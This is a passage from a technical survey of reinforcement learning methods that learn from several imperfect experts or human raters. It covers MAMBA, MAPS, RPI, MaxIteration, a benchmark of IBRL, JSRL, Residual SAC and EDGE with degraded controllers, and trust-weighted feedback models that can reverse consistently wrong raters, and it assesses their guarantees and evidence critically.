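An agent that breaks the first tie by going left earns 1. If it goes right, the right expert has the higher value from then on, and the agent earns 1/2. Both outcomes satisfy the theorem, which guarantees only 1/2. Max-aggregation does not depend on how the tie is broken here, because the best expert value is 3/4 after a move left and 1/2 after a move right.

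### How MAMBA learns the values

A real agent has to estimate the experts' values from experience. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, trains a separate learner policy and repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a switching time and an expert at random.
2. The learner acts until the switching time, and the expert then takes over and finishes the episode.
3. The rewards after the switch give one observed return for that expert, which the agent uses to update its estimate of the expert's value.
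4. The learner runs a full episode alone.
5. The agent scores the learner's actions against f̂, the highest of the estimated expert values in each state, and makes the actions with good scores more likely.

The score of an action at time *t* is a weighted sum of the advantages that follow:

Σ_i λ^i · [r_{t+i} + f̂(s_{t+i+1}) − f̂(s_{t+i})].

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on the experts' values. With λ = 0, the agent judges an action only by the immediate reward and f̂ in the next state. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the agent's own return minus f̂(s_t). Because f̂(s_t) is the same for every action in the state, errors in f̂ no longer bias the choice, but the agent is then doing ordinary reinforcement learning without guidance from the experts. Cheng and colleagues used λ = 0.9 in their main comparisons because it worked best in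 a test with one expert.

### The regret statement and its error terms

For λ = 0, the theorem compares the best of the learner's policies over *N* rounds with the experts' highest values in the starting states:

E[max_n V^{π_n}(s₀)] ≥ E[max_k V^k(s₀)] + Δ − ε − O(β + √(ν/N)).

Δ is never negative. It measures how much max-aggregation would gain over f in the states that the learner visits. The other terms can reduce the learner's return:

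- **Policy class (ε).** The learner's network may be unable to represent a policy as good as max-aggregation. The term is zero if it can.
- **Value estimation (β).** Errors in f̂ bias the learner's updates. More rounds do not shrink this term unless they also make the value estimates more accurate.
- **Regret.** The learner's average shortfall against the best policy in its class includes the bias β and a part due to noise, √(ν/N), where ν is the variance of the updates. The noise part shrinks as *N* grows.

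Both β and ν usually grow with the length of the episode. The theorem also assumes an optimizer whose regret stays within this limit.

This result is weaker than the one for exact values because it covers only the average over starting states, not every state the agent may reach, and only the best policy found during training. Later policies can be worse, so a designer has to identify the best one by testing.

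### What the 2020 experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks, using partly trained networks as experts, and reported the median of eight runs. In CartPole, the experts' scores ranged from 9 to 87. MAMBA learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning and than a method that imitated only the expert with the highest return. Adding experts weaker than the best one often helped, because a weaker expert can still have the highest value in some states.

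With a fixed number of episodes, each extra expert leaves less data for estimating the others' values. In two tasks where the experts were mediocre rather than bad, adding experts beyond a certain number made MAMBA perform worse.

In another CartPole test, the experimenters ordered the bad experts randomly, so an agent allowed only one expert often received a terrible one. With one expert, MAMBA learned more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning and so failed test 2. It learned much faster with several experts. A larger set was more likely to contain at least one useful expert.

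In the two tasks with the most complex bodies, the learner began by copying the best expert, because the older imitation method failed to reach the expert's level without this step. These results are therefore weaker evidence about whether MAMBA can find a good expert by itself. The experts also had some skill in every task. Cheng and colleagues write that an expert must behave meaningfully to be useful and cannot act completely at random.

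### One good expert and nine bad ones

Taking the highest of several estimates creates an error because the agent tends to pick an expert whose value it has overestimated. The following calculation, which is not from any of the papers, uses invented numbers and the same mix of experts that a reviewer raised for the reward-shaping algorithm.

One expert is worth exactly 1, and the agent knows this. The other nine are worth 0, but the agent's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard normal distribution. The estimate for any one bad expert stays below 1 with probability 0.841. All nine stay below 1 with probability

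0.841^9 ≈ 0.21,

so some bad expert looks best with probability of about 0.79. An agent that follows the highest estimate earns 0.21 on average, although the estimate it acts on averages about 1.55.

More data reduces the problem quickly. If the agent averages *n* independent returns for each bad expert, the standard error falls to 1/√n. Subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each estimate (a lower confidence bound) can have the same effect without new data.

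| How the agent estimates the bad experts' values | Probability that a bad expert looks best |
|---|---|
| One return each | 0.79 |
| Average of 4 returns each | 0.19 |
| Average of 9 returns each | 0.012 |
| Average of 16 returns each | 0.0003 |
| One return each, minus one standard error | 0.19 |
| One return each, minus two standard errors | 0.012 |
| One return each, plus one standard error | 0.998 |

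The lower bound works so well here only because the agent already knows the good expert's value. If its estimate for the good expert has the same standard error as the others, a bad expert has the highest estimate with probability about 0.66. Subtracting one standard error from all ten estimates leaves their order unchanged, so this probability stays the same.

Choosing experts by a lower bound on their value can even hurt. Suppose the agent knows that the nine bad experts are worth 0 and is unsure only about the good one. If it uses its estimate for the good expert directly, it wrongly prefers a bad expert 16% of the time. If it first subtracts one standard error from that estimate, this rises to 50%. A lower bound favours experts whose values are known more precisely, which helps only if those experts are the good ones.

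The last row of the table shows an upper confidence bound, which adds the standard error instead. This bound works very badly for choosing actions in this example, but it makes more sense for collecting data, because trying an overrated expert corrects the estimate.

### MAPS: choosing which expert to query

MAMBA picks the expert that finishes an episode at random, so with one good expert and nine bad ones it spends 90% of these trials on bad experts. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, proposed MAPS, which replaces the random choice with an upper confidence bound. In the state where the learner hands over, the agent picks

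k\* = argmax_k [V̂^k(s) + σ_k(s)].

V̂^k(s) is the estimated value of expert *k* in state *s*, and σ_k(s) measures its uncertainty. In tasks with continuous states, the agent trains several value networks per expert and uses the spread of their predictions as σ_k(s). In tasks with a finite number of states, the added term is √(2H² ln(2/δ) / N_k(s)), where *H* is the episode length, N_k(s) is the number of returns observed for expert *k* from state *s*, and δ is the accepted probability of error.

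Liu and colleagues prove limits on how many visits to a state the agent needs before it can identify the best expert there. Let Δ_i be the gap between the best expert's value and that of expert *i*; for the best expert itself, Δ_i is its lead over the runner-up. With *K* experts and leaving out constants, the limits are

- random choice: K · Σ_i (H/Δ_i)² · ln(K/δ);
- MAPS: K + Σ_i (H/Δ_i)² · ln(K/δ).

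MAPS saves visits over random choice mainly when the gaps between the best expert and the others are unequal. These formulas suggest that it saves a factor of about *K*, but the limit for random choice is looser than its proof requires. The last equation of that proof already holds after about K · (H/Δ_min)² · ln(K/δ) visits, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. If all the gaps are equal, as with nine equally bad experts, this is about the same as the limit for MAPS. Suppose instead that the best of ten experts leads one rival by 0.1*H* and the other eight by 0.5*H*. Leaving out the logarithm, random choice needs about 1,000 visits and MAPS about 230, because MAPS soon stops consulting the eight that are clearly worse.

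The proof covers only tasks in which the agent can return to exactly the same state, which a robot arm hardly ever does. It also limits the added term to a size that depends on the gaps, which the agent does not know beforehand.

The 2023 experiments used four simulated control tasks, each with three experts of different quality. Averaged over five runs, MAPS outperformed MAMBA, ordinary reinforcement learning and the best expert in three of the four tasks. In a running task with a good, a mediocre and a bad expert, MAPS soon consulted mostly the good one, while MAMBA kept consulting all three about equally often. The exception was a walking task. Liu and colleagues suspect that its experts were so good that their records contained few of the states a clumsy beginner gets into, so the value estimates for those states were inaccurate.

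A second version, MAPS-SE, also chooses when to hand control to an expert. The learner acts until it reaches a state where uncertainty about the most promising expert exceeds a threshold. MAPS-SE outperformed MAPS in the running task, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on the environment and that the threshold is hard to tune.

### Robust Policy Improvement: adding the learner to the set

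MAPS finds the best expert sooner, but it doesn't solve the problem of even that expert being bad. MAMBA and MAPS both score the learner against the experts' values, and they keep imitating the experts even if all of them are adversarial. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) addresses this with Robust Policy Improvement (RPI), an algorithm that treats the learner as one more expert.

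To choose who finishes an episode, RPI compares optimistic estimates for the *K* experts with a pessimistic estimate for the learner:

k\* = argmax { V̂^1(s) + σ_1(s), …, V̂^K(s) + σ_K(s), V̂^L(s) − σ_L(s) }.

*L* stands for the learner. If an expert's estimate is 5 and the learner's is 6.5, each with an uncertainty of 1, the rule compares the expert's estimate plus its uncertainty (6) with the learner's estimate minus its uncertainty (5.5) and gives the expert control. The learner keeps control only when its estimate exceeds the expert's by more than the two uncertainties combined.

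This rule is optimistic about experts, but it decides only whose returns the agent collects next. A separate, more cautious rule sets f̂, the value against which RPI scores the learner's actions. The agent finds the highest unadjusted estimate among the experts and the learner. If the uncertainty of that estimate is above a threshold Γ, the agent uses the learner's estimate instead.

The guarantee has the same form as MAMBA's, except that the set of experts includes the learner's policy from some earlier round. Adding this policy cannot lower the highest value in the set, so the benchmark is at least as high as MAMBA's. When every expert is bad, the benchmark is the learner's own earlier performance. The theorem then guarantees little about how good the final policy will be, but the learner can still improve from its own rewards.

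Liu and colleagues tested RPI on eight simulated tasks with three experts each, and it had the best average over five trials on every task. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is hard to interpret as evidence for test 2. They report matching the algorithms on both interactions with the environment and the data available for training the learner. Both can hardly match exactly, because an expert that finishes an episode uses up interactions without giving the learner any data of its own.

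Several tests used poor experts or none. In versions of the robot-arm tasks that gave a reward only for success, RPI outperformed MAMBA and MAPS when learning to open a tap from a bad expert. With a poor expert at closing a window, it also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning. With no experts, it did about as well as the ordinary method it is built on. The poor experts were networks saved early in training, so they were merely unskilled, and these tests do not show how well RPI would perform with an expert that consistently gives reversed advice.

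The choice of Γ mattered a great deal. The table gives the average return after 100 rounds. The Γ = 0 column approximates learning without advice, because at that setting the agent in practice never uses an expert's estimate to train the learner.

| Task | Γ = 0 | Γ = 0.5 | Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (Cheetah) | 252.7 | 291.2 | 53.4 |
| Walking (Walker) | 328.7 | 402.2 | 31.8 |
| Balancing a pole (Cartpole) | 445.7 | 670.4 | 301.7 |
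| Swinging up a pendulum | 34.2 | 38.0 | 54.3 |

With a threshold of 3, the agent accepted uncertain estimates. This was the worst setting tried in the first three tasks, where the agent did much worse than one that ignored the experts. In the pendulum task, where rewards are rare, it was the best setting tried. Liu and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default and leave designers to adjust it according to how much risk they will accept.

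Using confidence bounds in the selection rule raised the total return across the four tasks by 40% compared with a rule that ignores uncertainty and picks the highest average estimate. Most of this improvement came from the pole-balancing task, where the return rose from 354 to 670. Without that task, the improvement was about 13%.

### Estimating values where the agent goes

In one test of RPI, the running task, a mediocre expert surprisingly helped the learner more than a nearly optimal one. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent had learned the nearly optimal expert's values largely from that expert's own episodes. These seldom included the bad states a beginner reaches, so the estimates for those states were wrong. A good expert is not enough if the agent can't accurately estimate what that expert would achieve from the agent's current state.

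Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, designed an algorithm, MaxIteration, that estimates the values in exactly the states its policy reaches. It builds a max-following policy one time step at a time:

1. In the starting states, it lets each expert run to the end of an episode and fits an estimate of that expert's value.
2. It fixes the rule for the first step, which is to follow the expert with the highest estimate.
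3. It runs this rule for one step to find out which states come next, and estimates every expert's value in those states.
4. It fixes the rule for the second step, and continues in this way until the end of the episode.

With *K* experts and *H* steps, the algorithm fits about *HK* value estimates. It doesn't train a separate learner, so the policy-class error ε disappears. But the finished policy can only choose among the experts' own actions, and the agent still needs the experts after training.

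The theorem assumes a procedure that can fit each expert's values to any required accuracy in the states the agent samples. Under this assumption, Hussing and colleagues guarantee an expected return within O(ε) of a benchmark, where ε is now the accuracy the designer chooses. The benchmark is the expected return of the worst policy that always follows some expert whose value is within β of the highest, with β proportional to ε/H. They prove that even this worst policy competes with the best single expert, so the agent passes the weaker form of test 3 up to a small error.

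They use the worst such policy because small errors in the estimates can change which of several nearly tied experts an agent follows. In the left-right example, two agents with equally accurate estimates could get returns of 1 and 1/2.

The theorem requires extremely accurate value estimates. The average squared error of each estimate must be on the order of ε³/(K · H⁴). With ten experts, 100 steps and ε = 1, this is 10⁻⁹ if the unstated constant is 1, so the typical error would be about 0.00003, for returns that can be as high as 100. An agent may do well with much less accurate estimates, but the theorem would not apply to it.

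Hussing and colleagues don't aim for the optimal policy because of a 2024 result they cite. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn that policy in a certain family of tasks, even with a fitting procedure like theirs. Competing with max-following is possible under the same conditions, so an agent may be able to pass test 3 in tasks where it can't pass test 1.

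On simulated robot-arm tasks, a simplified version of the algorithm did at least as well as the individual experts in every case and significantly better in several.

### Harm while an expert is in control

All four algorithms learn an expert's value by letting it act, and none of the theorems limits the damage it may do. In Cheng and colleagues' CartPole experiments, MAMBA handed control to an expert four times in each of 100 rounds. With eight experts, each one, including the worst, took control about 50 times, in addition to running 16 full episodes before the main training began. Unlike a simulated cart, a robot arm may not be able to restart after every failure.

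When an expert takes over, it also starts from a state the learner produced, which the expert may never have entered on its own. For example, a controller that wipes a table safely from its usual starting position may press much too hard if it takes over when the arm is already bent against the table.

The confidence bounds in MAPS and RPI do not solve this problem. With them, the agent tries experts it knows to be bad less often, but it favors experts whose results are uncertain. RPI's pessimistic estimate of the learner's value also makes the agent hand control to experts more often, and it does not protect against what those experts do.

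Even exact values would not be enough for test 4, because a value is an average. Suppose one controller earns 100 in 99 of every 100 episodes and nothing in the other because it breaks the arm. Its value is 99. Another controller never breaks anything and always earns 95. A max-following agent picks the first controller and breaks an arm about once every 100 episodes. A designer could add a large penalty for breakage to the reward, but the agent would still have to see the arm break before its estimates reflected the penalty.

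## How expert-guided methods fared with deliberately degraded experts

When MAMBA or MAPS does badly, it is hard to tell whether the agent chose the wrong expert or relied on experts in the wrong way. Berthelot and colleagues removed the first possibility by giving the agent only one expert at a time. In a May 2026 benchmark, they compared five methods of learning with a flawed controller, including one of their own, and then deliberately made the controller worse.

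### The benchmark

All five methods use the same learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy against a critic and rewards it for keeping some randomness in its actions. SAC without an expert is the baseline. The team searched for good settings for each method on each task, then trained each method for one million steps, with 100 random seeds on three tasks and 50 on the fourth. The main results for MAMBA, MAPS and RPI used far fewer runs, between five and eight. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs.

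| Task | What the agent controls | Expert's return | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane3DCircle | An aircraft that has to fly a circle at a set altitude | 4,766 | 48% |
| FourTank | Two pumps that feed four connected tanks | 246 | 49% |
| GlassFurnace | The heating of a furnace with several zones | 4,315 | 75% |
| CheetahRun | A running animal with six motors | 291 | 29% |

Even before being degraded, most of these experts had built-in flaws. The first three are PID controllers, a common industrial type that reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The aircraft's controller has fixed settings, although its target direction constantly changes. FourTank's expert controls each tank level separately, although each pump affects several tanks. The CheetahRun expert repeats a fixed rhythm without observing the body.

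The team then degraded the experts and the conditions in three ways:

- Undertuning changes the controller's settings during training.
- Action bias is the constant offset described earlier, added to the expert's actions at deployment.
- Observation noise adds random errors to what the agent observes at each step after deployment.

These degraded runs used 50 seeds and lasted only 300,000 steps.

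### Five ways to use one expert

- IBRL comes from Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*. The expert and the learner each propose an action, and the agent takes the one with the higher critic estimate. The critic's own updates also assume that the agent will make this choice in the next state.
- JSRL-curriculum follows *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The expert controls the first part of each episode, and this part gets shorter as the agent improves.
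- JSRL-training-time is a variant in which the expert has control for a fixed fraction of training, after which the learner takes over for good.
- Residual SAC adds a learned correction to the expert's action, an idea from *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018). In this benchmark, the correction has a maximum size.
- EDGE, the team's own method, chooses at random between the expert's action and the learner's, with probabilities that depend on cautious estimates of their values.

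### A critic that stops learning about the learner

On FourTank, IBRL ended at 239.4 and SAC without an expert at 243.1, so the expert made the agent slightly worse. Berthelot and colleagues attribute this to a critic blind spot.

In a state where the critic rates the expert's action above the learner's, IBRL always takes the expert's action, so the agent collects no new evidence about what the learner's action would have done there. The error can therefore persist, as in AC-Teach, because an underestimated action is never tried. In IBRL it also affects how the learner improves, since the learner moves toward actions that the critic rates highly. If the critic's estimates near the learner's own actions are out of date, the learner changes in the wrong direction or does not improve. More experience does not help as long as the critic keeps rating the expert's action higher. According to the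 team, this lasts longest when the expert is about as good as the learner can become.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it caused the result on FourTank is weak. A one-sided test of whether IBRL did worse than SAC gave p = 0.031, for a difference of less than 2%. The team ran this test separately from its other comparisons, so it did not correct for multiple comparisons. On GlassFurnace, where IBRL was slightly ahead of SAC, the same test gave p = 0.995. Testing in the opposite direction would have given about 0.005, which is stronger evidence that the expert helped on GlassFurnace than there is that it hurt on FourTank. The team responded by narrowing its claim to experts that reach at least 90% of what SAC achieves alone, which leaves one task supporting the claim.

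Hu and colleagues had already warned that always taking the higher estimate could keep the agent from ever finding the best action. They proposed a soft version of IBRL, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's estimate and β controls how strongly the agent favours higher estimates. The soft version worked better than the ordinary one when the agent observed the state directly instead of through camera images. The benchmark tested the ordinary version, even though its tasks have no camera images.

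The ordinary version of IBRL did well on real robots with image inputs. When lifting a block from the hardest starting positions, the expert, an imitation policy, never succeeded, while IBRL succeeded in 95% of trials. When hanging a cloth on a hook, IBRL succeeded in 85% of trials and the expert in 65%. These experts left much more room for improvement than the one on FourTank, so the results don't contradict the narrower claim. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses both of IBRL's original rules.

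Shen and Sloth (2025), in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute IBRL's failures to the opposite error, rejecting the expert too often, because the critic may overestimate the learner's actions in unfamiliar states. Their method chooses between the two by comparing the critic's average estimate for the expert's actions in the demonstrated states, where it should be reliable, with its average estimate for the learner's actions in states from the agent's own experience. It did better than IBRL at opening a drawer in simulation, with two random seeds. They acknowledge that if the expert fails in new states, the agent may keep choosing it, because the method evaluates the expert only in the demonstrated states.

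### A correction that is too small

Residual SAC adds a limited correction to the expert's action, so it can't depart far from the expert. If the expert presses with 2 newtons where the task needs 10, and the correction can add at most 3, the arm can press with at most 5. On Plane3DCircle, Residual SAC scored 3,211, while IBRL, EDGE and JSRL-training-time all exceeded 9,000. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) had already criticized an earlier method for restricting its correction to a simple linear form, which limited how good the final controller could become.

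The limit doesn't fully explain Residual SAC's score. A correction of zero would reproduce the expert, whose average return was 4,766, so Residual SAC made the expert worse. Chance may account for some of the gap, since the expert's average comes from only 16 to 20 runs with a standard deviation of 89% of the mean. Taken at face value, though, the result fails even the weaker form of test 3.

The same limit helps when the expert is already good. On FourTank, the correction shrank toward zero and the agent performed about as well as the expert from the start, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps to catch up. Residual SAC was also the only method with a positive return on Plane3DCircle under deployment disturbances. Staying close to the expert limited both how much the agent could improve and how much its performance dropped, so the method did poorly on test 3 and best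 on the part of test 4 that the benchmark measured.

### Experience spoiled by an undertuned expert

JSRL-training-time had the best score on Plane3DCircle with an undegraded expert, 9,651, but undertuning the expert hurt it the most. With a strongly undertuned expert, its score fell to −6,590, while EDGE scored −4,745.

Berthelot and colleagues attribute the collapse to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that SAC learns from. The undertuned expert fills the buffer with poor flights before the learner takes over, and the learner must then start from this data without further help. On CheetahRun, JSRL-training-time also lost most of its clean score, and no other method with an expert had a comparable drop. Berthelot and colleagues expect the same failure wherever the expert used in training is noisy, undertuned or drifting.

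EDGE's lead in this test was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but both agents failed at a task on which the original expert scored 4,766. SAC without an expert scored −6,099 after a million steps. The runs with the degraded expert were much shorter, so they don't show whether either agent would have recovered once its own experience had replaced the expert's in the buffer.

### EDGE's gate

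EDGE trains several critics and gives each proposed action a lower confidence bound,

L(s,a) = μ(s,a) − κ · σ(s,a),

where μ is the average of the critics' estimates, σ is their standard deviation and κ sets the degree of pessimism. The expert then acts with probability

P(expert) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[L(s, a_expert) − L(s, a_learner)] / τ)).

When τ is small, the agent nearly always takes the action with the higher bound, but as τ grows, it becomes almost equally likely to take either action.

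For example, suppose the critics' estimates average 50 for the expert's action, with a standard deviation of 2, and 52 for the learner's action, with a standard deviation of 10. Choosing the higher average would always select the learner. With κ = 1, the lower bounds are 48 and 42, so with τ = 6 the expert acts 73% of the time. Under Thompson sampling with normally distributed draws, the expert would act 42% of the time.

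The probability never reaches 1, so the learner always has some chance to act, which is meant to prevent the blind spot. The learner's share of steps provably stays above a fixed minimum if the difference between the two bounds is limited, but that minimum can be too small to matter. With the τ of 0.24 chosen for GlassFurnace, a difference of 10 in the expert's favour would mean the learner acts on only about one step in 10^18.

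### Thompson sampling against pessimistic scoring

To find out which parts of EDGE mattered, the team replaced them one at a time. One version used Thompson sampling, as AC-Teach does. The table gives the scores on Plane3DCircle after 300,000 steps, with 50 seeds per version.

| How the agent chose between expert and learner | Return |
|---|---|
| Always the higher estimate, no confidence bound | 2,293 |
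| Always the higher lower confidence bound | 5,468 |
| Random gate, no confidence bound | 6,109 |
| Random gate with lower confidence bounds (EDGE) | 6,230 |
| Thompson sampling with two or four critics | 4,265 |
| Thompson sampling with ten critics | 4,190 |

Thompson sampling may have scored lower because a small set of critics underestimates uncertainty, so the draws hardly vary and the learner rarely gets to act. The team rejected this explanation because increasing the number of critics to ten did not help. But that test rules out only the error caused by having few critics. Ten networks trained on the same experience can still give similar estimates that are all wrong, as the evidence on ensembles in the AC-Teach section suggests.

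Berthelot and colleagues conclude that most of EDGE's advantage came from pessimism. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the random gate scored almost as well without the confidence bound. They are also inconsistent about whether that version used the critics' average estimate or their lowest, which would itself be a form of pessimism. Another explanation is that EDGE's randomness has a fixed width, τ, while the randomness in Thompson sampling disappears whenever the critics agree.

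The settings chosen for each task give some support to pessimism. The search selected the largest κ, 4.05, for Plane3DCircle, where trying an uncertain action is riskier because a crash ends the episode. It selected the smallest, 0.12, for FourTank, where no failure ends the episode.

The result may also reflect how fast the methods learn more than how well they finally perform. IBRL, which always takes the higher estimate, reached 9,499 after a million steps, slightly more than EDGE's 9,318. Thompson sampling might have caught up too, but the team did not run it that long. On CheetahRun, Thompson sampling scored 578, about the same as EDGE's 590, and on FourTank the differences between gates were within the noise. The evidence against Thompson sampling therefore comes from one task, and from a version that used settings chosen for EDGE.

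EDGE scored 185 on FourTank when a random policy replaced the expert, while its variants with the normal expert mostly scored between 240 and 245. So the gate did not learn to ignore a useless expert within 300,000 steps. EDGE also lets the learner observe the expert's internal state, such as a controller's accumulated error. Removing this information cut its return on Plane3DCircle by about 70%, so the method will probably work less well when the expert can supply only actions.

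### The decision rule

The team used its findings to advise designers. Expert quality is the expert's return as a percentage of the return SAC reaches without an expert.

| Situation | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of 90% or more, no early endings | Residual SAC | IBRL |
| Quality of 60% or less, no early endings | IBRL, JSRL-curriculum | Residual SAC |
| Failure can end an episode early | JSRL-curriculum, EDGE | Residual SAC |
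| The expert is undertuned during training | JSRL-curriculum, EDGE | JSRL-training-time |
| Action bias or noise at deployment | Residual SAC | None |

The first three rows assume clean conditions. If a designer expects both an undertuned expert and disturbances at deployment, no method was reliably best.

The measure of quality doesn't work for Plane3DCircle, one of the benchmark's own tasks, because SAC alone scored −6,099 there, which makes the expert's quality negative. The team instead describes this expert as reaching 50% of the best method's score, a figure that a designer would know only after training the other methods. GlassFurnace, at 80%, falls between the first two rows. The recommendation in the third row is EDGE, although IBRL and JSRL-training-time both scored higher on the only task with early endings.

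The team also advises designers to use the expert directly on FourTank and GlassFurnace, saying that no method that learned from the expert surpassed it within a million steps. The figures for FourTank fit this claim, but on GlassFurnace IBRL scored 5,413 and the expert 4,315.

Berthelot and colleagues identified the three failures after seeing the results and have not tested the rule on new tasks. All four tasks are simulations with frequent rewards and experts that the agent can consult in every state. The team was also testing its own method, EDGE, though it gave every method the same number of tuning trials and claims only that EDGE demonstrates useful design choices. The broad finding that the ranking of methods changes with the kind of error is better supported than the individual rows, because the differences on Plane3DCircle are large and the team ran many seeds.

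### Learning when to withdraw the expert

The decision rule requires a designer to judge the expert before training. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the agent set the expert's share of control from results. They divide each episode into blocks of 100 steps, and at the start of each block the expert takes control with probability λ. The agent raises λ if the expert's blocks earn more than the learner's by a set margin, and lowers it otherwise. The margin is needed so that the agent withdraws an expert that the learner has equalled but not surpassed. Without it, the expert kept a share of control in 13 of 25 simulated control tasks.

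One experiment tested whether λ, the expert's share, follows the expert's quality. The expert planned with an internal model of a cart and pole, and the masses in that model were made increasingly wrong. With the correct masses, λ reached zero after 9.8 million steps. With masses 90% too low, it reached zero after 2.2 million steps, and the learner still ended up performing better than an agent without an expert.

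In another task, a point had to cross a slippery lake full of holes. The expert planned a short route close to the holes without accounting for the slipping, and never reached the goal. An agent without an expert never left the start, while Affinita and colleagues' learner crossed in 98.5% of episodes and their version of JSRL in 28%. The expert's route was still useful because the learner could imitate most of it and learn from its own rewards where to keep further from the holes.

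These results also come from a team testing its own method, and the main comparison used five seeds per task. The share λ is the same in every state, so it cannot adjust for an expert that is good only in some states. The experiments did not test how well the learner handles noisy observations after training.

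## Learning which sources of feedback to trust, ignore or reverse

Consistently wrong advice is useful if the agent reverses it. But it is hard to identify which raters to reverse, especially when the agent has no reward signal of its own.

### Multiplying the trainers' odds

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, studied an agent with several trainers, who answer "right" or "wrong" after some of its actions. The consistency C_n of trainer *n* is the probability that an answer from that trainer is correct. With two possible actions, A and B, the answers give

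odds of A against B = Π_n (C_n / (1 − C_n))^(v_n),

where v_n is the trainer's number of votes for A minus the number for B. Calling B wrong counts as a vote for A. The agent then multiplies these odds by the odds from the policy it has learned from reward.

Suppose three trainers are right 80%, 80% and 20% of the time, and all three say that the wiping arm was right to press softly. The first two votes each multiply the odds in favour of pressing softly by 4. The third multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the three votes together give odds of 4 to 1. If the third trainer instead says that pressing softly was wrong, that vote multiplies the odds by 4, and the total rises to 64 to 1. The third trainer's vote therefore counts in reverse. A vote from a trainer who is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1, so it changes nothing.

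Multiplying the odds is correct only if the trainers make their mistakes independently. Suppose three trainers are each right 80% of the time, but all learned from the same manual and always give the same answer. The formula gives odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 that they are right, but the correct odds are 4 to 1, because the second and third answers add no evidence. The agent therefore expects the trainers to be wrong once in 65 cases, when they are wrong once in five. If its own experience favours a different action by 10 to 1, it should take that action, but it will follow the trainers because it overestimates their odds.

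Measuring each trainer's consistency more accurately does not help, because 80% is already correct for all three. The formula also treats repeated answers from one trainer as independent, so a trainer who misunderstands one state and gives the same wrong answer five times contributes odds of 4^5, or 1,024 to 1, for that answer. Reward models also share errors, as a later section reports.

### Estimating consistency from the task reward

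The agent does not know the consistency levels at first, so it estimates them with the help of the task reward. If a trainer has called an action right h⁺ times and wrong h⁻ times, and P is the probability that the action is the best one, the estimate is

C = (P · h⁺ + (1 − P) · h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻).

P depends on the agent's own policy and on the trainer's feedback, weighted by the current estimate of C. The agent therefore alternates between calculating P and C until both values stop changing. It starts with C = 0.5, which gives the feedback no weight, so the first value of P comes from reward alone.

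For example, a trainer might call one of two actions right eight times and wrong twice. If the agent's experience of reward gives that action a 90% chance of being the best, the first estimate of C is 0.74, and it settles near 0.8. If experience gives the action a 10% chance, the same feedback produces a first estimate of 0.26, which settles near 0.2. If experience favors neither action, the estimate stays at 0.5 and the agent ignores the trainer. The agent averages these estimates over the states it visits to get one consistency level per trainer.

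Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid, averaging over 200 runs. They simulated eight trainers with consistency levels from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates of these levels converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without trainers. In tests with a single trainer, one with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8. An agent that wrongly assumed a level of 0.8 did much worse. With no reliable trainer for comparison, the agent must have learned from reward that the 0.2 trainer's feedback should be reversed.

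The method works only with a limited number of separate states and actions. It also gives each trainer a single level, so it cannot describe a trainer who is wrong only in certain situations. Yamagata and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

### Trust values for preference labels

Many designers ask for feedback because they cannot write down a reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a rater watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. A neural network learns a reward that agrees with these answers, and the agent trains on this reward instead of a task reward like the one in Pac-Man.

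Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, proposed a method for this setting called TriTrust-PBRL. It learns one reward for everyone and a trust value α_k for each rater *k*. If ΔR is the learned reward of the first record minus that of the second, the model gives

P(rater *k* prefers the first) = σ(α_k · ΔR), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With ΔR = 2, a rater should prefer the first record 88% of the time if their trust is 1, 50% if it is 0, and 12% if it is −1. The Boltzmann-rational model described earlier covers only raters with trust 1.

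The agent learns the trust values by gradient descent, raising the probability that the model gives to the actual answers. Each answer changes α_k in proportion to

(y − σ(α_k · ΔR)) · ΔR,

where y is 1 if the rater preferred the first record and 0 otherwise. Take ΔR = 2 again and a rater whose trust is 0. An answer that agrees with the learned reward pushes trust up by 1 unit, and an answer that disagrees pushes it down by 1. A reliable rater's trust therefore rises, while a rater who usually disagrees ends up with negative trust. For a rater who answers at random, the pushes cancel on average. If such a rater starts with a trust of 1, agreement adds only 0.24 and disagreement subtracts 1.76, so trust moves back towards zero.

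Hosseini and colleagues found that this rule was not stable enough by itself. They pass each α_k through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then divide by the largest absolute value among the raters. Every α_k starts at 0.01, so all raters begin with a trust of 1. They also weight each rater's labels by the absolute value of that rater's trust, which reduces the influence of random raters sooner.

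With this weighting, training could lower its error by giving less weight to whichever rater the reward currently fits worst. To prevent this, the method uses two losses. The first updates the reward while holding the trust values and weights fixed. The second omits the weights and updates the trust values while holding the reward fixed.

### Why preference labels cannot settle the direction

All of these trust updates compare the raters with the learned reward. If that reward is backwards, reliable raters look like adversaries and adversaries look reliable. The labels cannot reveal the error, because

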